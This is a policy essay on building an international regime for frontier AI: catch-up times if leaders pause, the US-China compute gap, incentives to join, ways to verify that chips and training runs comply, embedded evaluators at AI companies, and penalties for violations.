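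As of December 2026, the leading builders of frontier models are the United States and China. The suppliers are spread across more countries. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan using machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and South Korean firms make much of the memory. Including Taiwan in a treaty open to all states would be difficult because most governments do not recognise it as a state. Hosts such as the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia matter mainly because the chips are in their territory, so their governments can admit or refuse inspectors.

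### How long outsiders can be ignored

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks. At that rate, a developer 7.2 months, or two doublings, behind the leader has a quarter of the leader's time horizon.

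If the leader stops and the outsider keeps its pace, the outsider catches up after 7.2 months. A year after the leader stops, the outsider is 4.8 months ahead, and its horizon is about 2.5 times as long as the leader's. The leader loses its lead if it holds back for longer than the outsider's lag, unless the outsider joins or is slowed down.

If $L$ is the lag in months, $d$ the doubling time so far and $d_o$ the outsider's doubling time from now on, the outsider catches up after

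$$T = L \times \frac{d_o}{d}$$

Halving the outsider's pace doubles $T$ to 14.4 months. $T$ is also 14.4 months if the outsider keeps its pace and the leader slows to half speed instead of stopping. If both go at half speed, the outsider never catches up. A leader worried about outsiders can therefore stay ahead longer by slowing down rather than halting, though it gains less safety.

As long as the outsider's pace doesn't change, $T$ equals its lag in months, whatever the doubling time. The doubling time matters when evaluators know how much weaker the outsider's models are but not how many months they lag. A fourfold gap closes in 7.2 months at the current rate, but would take 14 months at one doubling every 7 months, the rate METR (2026) reported for 2019 to 2025.

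One of two published checks on these figures, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the calculation uses only the doubling time.

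The second, more critical check is *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compared estimates based on METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than the trend implied. If Naam is right, a fourfold gap in real work takes longer than 7.2 months to close, but a follower that is seven months behind in real work would still need about seven months to catch up.

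The formula also treats the follower's progress as independent of the leader's, so it may underestimate or overestimate the follower's speed. A follower can save time by skipping approaches that the leader has found useless, but it may stall once there is nobody ahead to copy.

### How far behind China is

The gap in computing power looks very large. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest sites, in Inner Mongolia, using satellite images bought by Epoch AI, the research group they work with. They estimated how much electricity the computers could use from the type, size and number of cooling units, and which chips were there from Huawei's sales. They estimated that the chips in operation match about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a common unit for such comparisons, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000.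 That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with a range of about 3 to 12 percent if the figure for Colossus is right.

Comparing only the largest sites can mislead, because a country can spread its chips over many smaller ones. But total production shows a similar gap. According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Huawei is on course to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia and is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

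Chinese models are much closer to American ones than this would suggest. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, puts the American lead at three to six months and expects it to grow to nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, also gives nine months as the upper end. At METR's rate, a nine-month lead means a horizon nearly six times as long, but if the United States stopped and China kept its pace, China would catch up in only nine months.

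One reason is that Chinese companies rent chips abroad. They have remote access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s this year and were expected to have 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*. One million is about 12 times Horinger's capacity. It is also more than the combined power of all the Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's main AI chip, sold by the end of March, which equals about 690,000 H100s on Cottier and Bye's figures.

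Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has restricted this supply by requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If doubling the time between releases halved the pace of progress, a company six months behind its rivals would need a year to reach the point where they had stopped.

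The other part of the explanation, distillation, is disputed. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to build competing models this way, but distillation is common and not in itself illegal. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed US official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

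This disagreement affects which states have to take part in a slowdown. If the US official is right, an American pause would also slow China, because Chinese developers would soon run out of stronger models to learn from. If distillation is one factor among several, they would keep advancing. Nobody outside the companies can currently settle the question, and if the United States paused on the assumption that China would slow too, it would lose its lead if that assumption was wrong.

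Chip controls can substitute for Chinese participation for months, perhaps a year, but they become weaker as Huawei improves, and they give Beijing a strong reason to support Huawei. The Chinese edition of the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* cites an Associated Press report from June that export controls were helping Chinese chip makers to grow. The newspaper has an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible, since companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to use other suppliers. China belongs in the smallest sufficient group for any restraint on frontier models meant to last more than about a year.

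### What a state gains by joining

A government joins a regime if it expects to be better off inside. Let $c$ be the yearly cost of following the rules, $b$ the safety a state gains from its own compliance, $m$ the money or other help it receives, and $t$ the trade it loses for each member that restricts trade with outsiders. With $k$ members, the state joins if

$$b + m + tk \geq c$$

As an invented example, suppose compliance costs a state $3 billion a year and brings it $1 billion in safety, and each member's trade limits would cost an outsider $0.1 billion. Without financial aid, the state joins only once there are 20 members. With $1.5 billion a year in aid, it joins once there are five. Aid is therefore most useful early on, when the threat of losing trade is still small. If other states are in the same position, the payments can stop once there are 21 members, because a state that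 left would face trade limits from the other 20 and lose as much as it would by staying. The two most successful efforts to bring states in, on nuclear weapons and the ozone layer, used benefits of this kind.

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return they got a right to civil nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All but a few states have joined. In 1963 US President John F. Kennedy feared there would be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the following decade, and today there are nine. The treaty is only part of the reason, because American protection also persuaded allies such as West Germany that they didn't need their own bomb.

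India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003. The nuclear powers recognised by the treaty still have thousands of warheads, which many other members regard as a broken promise. In 2008 the main suppliers of nuclear technology made an exception that let India buy it without joining, so India got much of the benefit of membership without giving up its nuclear weapons.

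Sharing the technology can also spread the danger. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that countries that received civil nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller disputes the wider fear that civil programmes lead to weapons, partly because a civil programme makes it easier for others to detect and punish a military one.

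AI benefits are easier to share safely than nuclear technology in one respect, because the supplier can withdraw access. A company can let hospitals abroad use a model over the internet while it keeps the weights at home, and it can cut off a customer who misuses the model. Canada could not take back India's plutonium. But governments that depend on such a service may find it a poor reward because they can lose access to it. The United States showed in June that it could make a company withdraw its best models overnight, and a health ministry abroad would have had no say.

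The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, came closer to solving its problem. About two dozen states signed at first. Members agreed to stop trading in the chemicals with states that stayed out, gave developing countries ten more years to comply, and in 1990 set up a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to substitutes. China and India, which had refused to join without such help, joined in 1991 and 1992, and by 2009 every UN member had joined. The parties have phased out about 99 percent of the controlled chemicals.

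In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett attributes much of this to the trade limits. A threat to restrict trade often fails because it hurts the country that makes it. Members had their own reason to carry out this threat, since otherwise factories could have moved to non-member countries and sold the chemicals back. Once most trading partners had joined, staying out made little sense. The money addressed a separate objection from poor countries, which had done little to cause the damage and saw no reason to pay for repairing it.

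The ozone case was easy, however. A few companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes were within reach, and the United States expected to gain so much from avoided skin cancer that it would have acted alone. Even so, emissions of one banned chemical rose again after 2012, and scientists traced a large part of the increase to eastern China.

Trade limits on AI could work in a similar way. Members could sell advanced chips and access to frontier models freely to one another, and restrict sales to states that refuse the rules. China can't get the present American controls lifted by accepting safety rules, so the controls give it no reason to join. Washington kept them out of the September talks with Beijing. There is a case for keeping the controls, since the chips could also serve the Chinese military, which would remain a rival whatever China agreed about testing. But Washington will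 have to decide how much of its lead in chips it would trade for Chinese participation, perhaps starting with licences for data centres that accept inspection.

### Rival groupings

Governments have formed several groups so far, but none matches the smallest group that would be sufficient. Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains that was due to reach 24 members in June, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026).

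The signatories promise to protect sensitive technologies and the ports, energy networks and communications that AI depends on. They plan five working groups, including ones on "pro-innovation" policy and supply chain security, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). ifeng's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) reports that the declaration sets no common list of controlled technologies and no binding limits on exports to China. It also reports that the *Financial Times* expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within days. Some EU members worried that Washington's rules were too broad and might limit their freedom to regulate.

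The rewards for members are also uncertain. In March the US State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the money had been approved by Congress or spent.

The signatories include several suppliers and hosts whose help a regime would need. But the group aims to secure the technology for its members, and nothing in the published account obliges anyone to test a model before using it. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the group an "exclusive small circle" that politicises the supply chain and will raise costs for its own members. The complaint about exclusion is fair when applied to a safety regime, since no agreement on frontier models can work for long without China. It is weaker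 when applied to trade, because China also uses its hold on critical minerals as leverage, and countries are entitled to want more than one supplier.

China launched its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 signatories, mostly low- and middle-income countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). WAICO puts technology transfer and development ahead of the safety and rights that Western-led groups emphasise. The United States has not joined, so WAICO can't govern frontier AI either, but it offers something to countries that other groups had mostly left out.

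In 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the G7's statement on AI and the declaration from the first AI safety summit. It found that seven countries belonged to all seven initiatives, while 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belonged to none. The count leaves out the UN's own work, in which all countries can take part, but it still shows who was writing the early rules.

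Many governments would rather not choose between the groups. A September report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington found that many middle powers take part in several groups at once, according to Science and Technology Daily's Chinese edition. This could help a later agreement, because these countries know both sides' rules and have a reason to keep them compatible.

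### The Global South's case

Washington and Beijing mostly see a poor country as a possible weak link or a possible ally. Its own government is likely to think first about how little access it has to AI. According to Mills, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, says that researchers and developers in all 54 countries of Africa have fewer than 1,000 GPUs (the type of chip that runs AI) available to them. Even if all of these were H100s, they would amount to about one eightieth of the computing power at Horinger. In a district with one doctor, never getting to use AI may be a serious harm.

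On this view, access is a matter of fairness and should not depend on whether a country is dangerous enough to need an incentive to cooperate. Countries that did little to create the risks will suffer from a pandemic or a cyberattack like everyone else, and will find it harder to recover. They also remember the nuclear bargain, in which the states that already had the technology kept it and wrote the rules for the others. In July 2024, the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution, proposed by China, on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, and the United States did not oppose it.

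The common objection that spreading computing power spreads danger is a weak reason to refuse a shared pool of 10,000 H100s. The pool would give African researchers more than ten times the chips that Gill counted, but it would still be less than 1 percent of Colossus 2 and could not train a frontier model. People could use it to run a dangerous open-weight model, but they can already rent chips for that, and a pool that checks its users would be easier to monitor than a commercial cloud.

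A harder problem is that the money may not arrive. The UN's advisory body proposed a Global Fund for AI in 2024. By September 2026 the General Assembly had acted on the body's proposals for a scientific panel and a global dialogue, but not on the fund. Governments asked to screen DNA orders or police published models have good reason to want the help before they start.

### Small clubs and universal membership

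A small group can agree on more than a large one, and do so faster. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue that states can achieve deeper cooperation by starting with a few committed members and admitting others later than by admitting everyone at the start. When every state is a member from the start, the least willing ones weaken the rules, as Russia and the United States did in Geneva.

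But a club's founders write rules that suit themselves, and states that join later have to accept them unchanged. India would probably have stayed out of the ozone agreement if members had refused to reopen it and add the fund. A club also encourages other states to form a rival one, and if the two had incompatible safety tests, developers could be free to pick the easier.

The number of states that must take part should depend on the rule. The United States, China and the main chip suppliers could agree limits on frontier models among themselves, while rules on DNA screening and published model weights need almost every state. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) publishes a November statement that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models alone. That is true, but it doesn't follow that every state must take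 part in every rule.

States left out of the frontier talks would still be affected by the results. They could reasonably ask for published entry terms, a share of the benefits, and a vote on the rules they are expected to enforce. China is in a different position because it is the closest competitor of the United States and its partners. If they wrote the limits on frontier models first and invited China to sign afterwards, they would be asking it to accept limits that it had no part in setting, at a level where they were ahead.

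## Checking that states and companies comply

If the United States, China and the main chip suppliers agreed on limits for frontier models, each would want to know whether the others were complying. None could be certain, because no treaty is "100% verifiable", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011). Negotiators have therefore long had to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

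### The standard from arms control

The usual answer comes from Paul Nitze, who led the American delegation when talks on what became the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty began in 1981. The treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In a speech in December 1987, a week after the signing, Nitze said that the United States had to be able to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond as necessary". The CIA's declassified *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988) contains the text. At the Senate hearings on the treaty, he added that the purpose was to "deny the other side the benefit of the violation", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2008).

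By this standard, a regime can miss some cheating and still be adequate. Nitze conceded that the Soviet Union could hide missiles on its territory. But it could not test them, train crews or maintain their bases without revealing the violation, so it could keep a significant secret force only "at great cost and risk, and with steadily decreasing reliability", he said in testimony reported in *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*.

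A hidden AI model would not decline in the same way. Its developer could test it inside one building, on the chips that trained it, and satellite photographs would not reveal the tests. A secret model would normally soon be out of date, but if everyone else had stopped at an agreed limit, it would stay ahead for as long as they complied.

American officials have disagreed about whether small violations of arms control treaties matter. In the 1970s they called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if they could catch militarily significant violations in time. The Reagan administration wanted "effective" verification, which would also catch lesser cheating, because it thought a state that broke treaties at will did political damage even if it gained no military advantage. The Congressional Research Service notes that, in practice, officials defending a treaty used the two standards in much the same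 way.

The stricter version suits AI better. Nobody can say exactly how much computing power makes a model dangerous, so a violation that looks marginal may be significant. A developer that gets away with a training run 5 percent over the limit also learns that it could probably get away with exceeding it by 10 percent.

### Deadlines for detection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites around the world, has quantified the standard. It defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material that might be enough for one bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. It then estimates the conversion time, meaning how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb if it had already built and tested everything else. Plutonium metal takes 7 to 10 days, plutonium in spent reactor fuel takes one to three months, and low-enriched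 uranium takes three to twelve months.

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes IAEA guidance that inspectors should detect a theft in roughly the conversion time, which is the time needed to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. An older edition of the IAEA's glossary sets goals of one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The one-month goal is too slow for material that is already metal, because an inspector who came once a month could arrive weeks after the state had finished the parts.

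For AI, a significant quantity would be enough computing power to train a model past the agreed limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) studies methods for overseeing thousands of advanced chips running for several months, and suggests that a practical regime might monitor only much larger operations. The equivalent of conversion time is breakout time, which is how long a violator needs, from the start of a violation, to gain the advantage the rule is meant to deny it.

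Breakout time depends on how far the violator has got. A developer that starts training a forbidden model from scratch is like a state with low-enriched uranium, and inspectors have months to catch it. A developer that has finished a model and promised not to use it is like a state that already has weapons-grade uranium, and could break its promise within hours. Inspections can therefore support a limit on training, but a ban on using a finished model requires control over the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests security strong enough to keep the weights inside one data centre, which inspectors would then watch closely. If a developer publishes the weights, the violation is immediately visible but irreversible.

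### The odds of catching a violation

Suppose inspectors have a 30 percent chance of detecting a violation in any month while it continues. If each month is an independent chance, the probability of detecting a violation that lasts $m$ months is

$$P = 1 - 0.7^m$$

This gives an 88 percent chance of detecting a six-month violation and a 51 percent chance of detecting a two-month one. But Nitze's standard also requires time to respond. If governments need two months to agree on a response and carry it out, detection is useful only if it comes at least two months before the violation ends.

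| Length of violation | Chance of detection before it ends | Chance of detection with two months left |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 88% | 76% |
| 4 months | 76% | 51% |
| 3 months | 66% | 30% |
| 2 months | 51% | 0% |

Better algorithms move violators down this table by reducing the computing they need. Suppose a forbidden model takes 10,000 chips six months to train, or 60,000 chip-months. If researchers find a method that needs only a third as much computing, the same chips finish in two months. The inspectors' chance of catching the violation in time then falls from 76 percent to zero, even though they are as good as before. The violator could instead train for six months with about 3,300 chips, which are easier to hide.

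Growth in the number of chips has a similar effect. Suppose a state declares 1 million chips and inspectors can account for their use to within 2 percent. The work of 20,000 chips could then go unnoticed, which is enough to train the forbidden model in three months with the old method or one month with the new one. If the state doubles its stock of chips, these times halve. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall every year.

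*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that experts lower the limit on computing whenever a new model matches an old one's performance with less computing. This would keep the limit meaningful, but each reduction would bring smaller data centres under inspection, and eventually the rules would reach ordinary businesses. Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime could hold back a given capability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to understand the newest capabilities and build defences before those capabilities spread. Governments could gain more time if they also limited chip production, but at considerable cost.

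The 88 percent figure also assumes that the chance of detection each month is independent of the results in earlier months. Suppose half of all violators have a hiding place that the inspectors' methods can't detect, while the other half face a 60 percent chance of detection each month. The average chance of detection in the first month is still 30 percent, but the chance over six months is only 50 percent. More visits of the same kind would not help, and inspectors would need a method that could find the hiding place.

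False alarms limit how sensitive a method can be. If inspectors watch 200 data centres and each has a 1 percent chance of setting off a false alarm each month, they will have to investigate about two false alarms a month. Governments that grow used to false alarms may hesitate when an alarm is real.

### Finding the chips

Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' task into four parts. Inspectors have to show that developers used their declared chips as they claimed, that this use followed the rules, that nobody did other large jobs on the same chips, and that nobody has a secret data centre. A violator will choose whichever form of cheating is hardest to detect. If inspectors have a 90 percent chance of catching each of three forms and a 20 percent chance of catching the fourth, they have a 20 percent chance of catching a careful violator.

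Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found nothing wrong. After the war, they discovered a large secret weapons programme. This led the agency to begin work in 1993 on ways to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct.

For AI, the search for undeclared sites would start with a chip registry, a record of each advanced chip's serial number, owner and location from manufacture to disposal. Inspectors would check a random sample of the chips. If 1 percent were missing from their declared locations, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The registry would reveal where a country keeps its computing power, which is sensitive information, but it would not reveal any models or code.

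The talks on New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, are a precedent. The American side wanted a unique number on every missile. *The New START Verification Regime* (Gottemoeller, 2020) reports that the Russians objected and at one point argued that numbers on the sides of missiles would interfere with their flight. The two presidents had to discuss the issue before both sides agreed to use the existing serial numbers. Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators, calls these numbers vital to verifying the treaty.

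Governments could start a chip registry now, but it would have gaps. Owners might not declare chips they bought before it began, and smuggled chips would go unregistered. Chinese factories would have to report their output and let foreigners check it. A registry would also record where a chip is but not who uses it, which is a serious weakness because Chinese companies rent so much computing power abroad. Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore require sellers of computing power to check their customers' identities, as banks do.

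Data-centre inspections are also possible with present technology. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who count the chips and install cameras to make sure no one removes any. Under New START, Russian and American inspectors counted warheads without seeing them. The host opened the front of a missile and put soft covers over the objects inside. If there were more objects than declared warheads, inspectors used a radiation detector to confirm that the extra ones were not nuclear. In the treaty's first 11 months, the Americans made 16 inspections and the Russians 17. Such visits disrupt work. A nuclear base more or less had to shut down while inspectors were there, sometimes for days. Data-centre inspections would also show little about what the chips have been computing.

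Inspectors can't visit a site they don't know about. Satellite images help, but even when Epoch AI's researchers knew where to look, at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, the top of their estimated range was about four times the bottom. A state that wanted to hide a data centre could put it underground or spread its training across many small sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore consider tracking chips more reliable than searching for buildings.

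### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors have located the chips, they have to find out what the chips are computing without learning the developer's secrets. This is harder than counting covered warheads because a thief could carry a model's weights out on a disk.

One way to check a developer's account of a training run is to repeat part of it. During training, the developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the data and code. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random, rerun the training from the copy saved at the start of each, and compare the result with the next copy. If the two roughly match, the developer probably did the training it declared.

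To detect undeclared work, sensors would measure how much power the chips drew, and inspectors would compare this with what the declared jobs should have needed. If a job that should take three months took four, the developer may have used some of the chips' capacity for something else.

The repeated runs would take place on a separate set of computers that both sides trust. The inspectors would supply and guard the machines, while the developer would guard the building and control what leaves it, which would ideally be little more than a pass or fail result. No such facility is ready for use between rival states. A developer might also forge records that pass the check, and small jobs could go undetected if they fall within the sensors' margin of error.

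Network taps would give a more direct view by copying a random sample of the data that chips send one another, which analysts could compare with the declared job. This data is highly sensitive, so both sides would have to examine the taps' design, and the taps could not be connected to the internet. Taps are useless if the traffic is encrypted and inspectors have no key. Manufacturers would also have to redesign some of the equipment around the chips for taps to cover all communication between them.

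Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder approach, which is to group chips in sets of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each set and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a model's written answers but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during a big training run. Inspectors would need to check only the cables, not the code, so inspections would reveal almost nothing confidential. The limit would weaken if researchers found ways to train models with less communication between chips, and it would not stop anyone misusing a finished model.

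The chips themselves would provide the most complete information. Built-in security features could make each chip sign a record of the code and data it ran, and a feature called confidential computing would let inspectors test a model without either side seeing the other's material. AISI has tried existing versions in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

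On-chip features are also the hardest to trust between rivals, because each side would depend on chips that the other might have designed, made or tampered with. Researchers found 55 flaws in Intel's and AMD's versions of such features in 2024 alone. Engineers can fix some flaws with new software, but others are permanent. Nvidia shipped about 4 million data-centre chips in 2023, and replacing that many at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The surge in AI-assisted searches for software flaws in 2026 could help designers test these features before building them in, but it would also help a state trying to defeat them later.

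Some designs go further and prevent a chip from running a forbidden job. This would work even in a data centre that inspectors had never found. But whoever controlled the permissions could switch off a rival's computers, so few governments would accept it unless several parties had to approve every block.

### Asking people, and spying

The remaining methods depend on how hard it is for a large group to keep a secret. Whistleblower programmes would let staff report violations in confidence, perhaps for a reward. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies. Both methods could uncover any kind of violation, and governments could start using them quickly. Inspectors would have to keep to an agreed list of narrow questions, since engineers who know about a secret training run could also reveal how to copy it.

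These methods work much better against a large project than a small one. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, according to Baker and colleagues. If each member of a group that size had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94 percent chance of at least one report. With 20 hand-picked people, the chance would be 18 percent. A state can also watch and threaten its engineers, so regular private meetings with inspectors would be safer for staff than a telephone line that only a whistleblower would call.

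As AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people will know what a company is training. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train the AI systems that do this work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A developer could remove this behaviour, but the people who removed it would know about the violation and might report it.

National intelligence agencies can monitor states and companies without their permission. They caught Russia violating the INF Treaty with a new cruise missile by monitoring the missile's flight tests. American inspectors had lived beside a Russian missile factory at Votkinsk for almost 20 years, but Gottemoeller points out that they would not have found this missile, because another factory made it. Training an AI model has no equivalent of a flight test, so agencies would have to depend more on informants, intercepted messages and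 hacking.

Other governments also find it hard to check what an intelligence agency tells them. In 2003 the United States presented the UN Security Council with intelligence about Iraqi weapons that turned out to be wrong. If the Chinese government were accused of a secret training run because of American intelligence, it would remind everyone of this. Intelligence is therefore most useful for deciding where inspectors should look, and an inspection regime should give them the right to go there at short notice.

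### How the methods work together

Baker and colleagues list six layers of verification: on-chip features, network taps, power sensors combined with repeated runs, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They designed each layer to cover all four parts of the inspectors' task, with help from chip tracking or locked equipment where the devices can't detect a hidden site. If one layer failed, the others could still catch a violation.

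Imperfect checks can be powerful in combination. The Arms Control Association article lists six things a state must do to hide an underground nuclear test, such as trapping the radioactive gases and concealing the earth it dug out. A state with a 90 percent chance of success at each would have only about a 50 percent chance of hiding one test and a 15 percent chance of hiding three. A secret training run would likewise require chips that nobody missed, a large supply of power and a staff that kept quiet.

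But these obstacles are less independent than the calculation assumes. A government that owns the power company, guards the building and employs the engineers can deal with several at once. The six layers are also mostly undeveloped. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the methods they studied needed years of research, and a year later Baker and colleagues expected that violators could get around the on-chip and off-chip devices until researchers made substantial progress. Methods that rely on people, spies and simple inspections are available sooner. They might well uncover a training run with hundreds of staff and 100,000 chips, but one with 20 staff and 5,000 chips would have a good chance of escaping detection.

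### Assessors inside AI companies

The closest thing to working verification of frontier developers is voluntary. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six members of METR's staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside large banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and narrower publishing rights.

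A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work as embedded assessors. All four study how AI models behave or work internally, and each has an agreed scope. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), they publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

People who work inside a company can ask follow-up questions, notice what staff worry about and see models that the company has not released. This requires no new hardware and is much better than testing a finished model from outside for a few days. It could also help with the problem of models that companies use only internally.

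However, six people can't read everything, and even Anthropic's own first search of its test records missed one of the four break-ins it later reported. The arrangement is also weaker than the comparison with bank examiners suggests, because banks can't choose their examiners, who have legal powers to demand documents. The AI companies chose their assessors and agreed the terms with them, and an assessor who wants to stay has a reason to avoid a quarrel with the company.

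It is reasonable to let a company redact a report to protect model weights, security arrangements or instructions for a weapon, but it would be dangerous if the company could also hide a bad result. To guard against this, assessors could state publicly how much the company removed and on what grounds, and give the full text to a government body. Delays can also make a report out of date. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a report delayed by that long describes a model with half the time horizon of the newest one.

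These agreements are between companies and private organisations, which is their main weakness for a treaty. If an American company chose the assessors, the Chinese government would have no reason to accept their report as proof that the United States is complying, and the American government would not accept a report from assessors chosen by a Chinese company. A joint team of American and Chinese assessors would be more convincing, but neither government is likely to let the other's nationals work inside its leading laboratories. The two governments could start with a less sensitive task, such as each repeating a small training run that the other has declared, using an old model whose secrets no longer matter.

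## Responding to violations and emergencies

Detecting violations achieves little if violators face no consequences. A regime needs penalties that deter states from deliberately breaking the rules, and a way to contain harm already under way, whether or not it was intentional. Penalties require proof of who did what, but they can come months later and still deter if states expect them. Containment has to start within hours, usually before anyone knows the cause.

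### When a penalty deters

Let $p$ be the chance that others detect a violation, $F$ the penalty and $G$ the gain from cheating. The penalty deters a state that weighs these up if

$$pF > G$$

With a 50 percent chance of detection and a gain of 10, the penalty must exceed 20.

This assumes that the violator keeps its gain even when caught. If inspectors catch it early enough to take the gain away, as Nitze wanted, it gains only when it goes undetected. The condition becomes $pF > (1-p)G$, and the penalty only has to exceed 10.

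Other states also have to act on the violations they find. Suppose a violator gains 10, keeps the gain even if caught, and has a 50 percent chance of being caught. If other states punish only two in five of the violators they catch, the chance of punishment is 20 percent, and the penalty must exceed 50 to deter. A penalty of 25 that always follows detection would work better, because the violator's expected loss would be 12.5 rather than 10. Some violations can't be deterred by any penalty. A state that expects a secret model to make it dominant for good might value that at 1,000, so even a penalty that always follows detection would have to exceed 2,000. Other states can't threaten a loss that large short of war, so only early detection helps.

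Harsh penalties can also discourage governments from reporting violations. Suppose a government discovers that one of its laboratories has broken a limit. If it hides the breach, it faces a 50 percent chance of a penalty of 20, which is an expected penalty of 10. It will report the breach only if the penalty for doing so is less than 10. Governments will therefore report fewer accidents under a regime that punishes accidents as severely as deliberate cheating.

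### Why powerful states are hard to punish

Cutting off chips hurts a country that imports them, although the chips it already has keep working for years. It hurts China less, because Huawei makes its own. Washington also already withholds many of its best chips from China, so it can't threaten to cut those off. Shared benefits, such as access to frontier models, are likewise useful as a penalty only after the other side has come to rely on them, and withdrawing them may hurt hospitals more than the officials who broke the rule.

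Closing markets can do more damage, but it hurts both sides. In October 2025 China tightened its controls on exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need, and Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. Within a month, both governments had backed down. Smaller countries that trade with both would have even more to lose, and each would prefer to let the others impose the sanctions.

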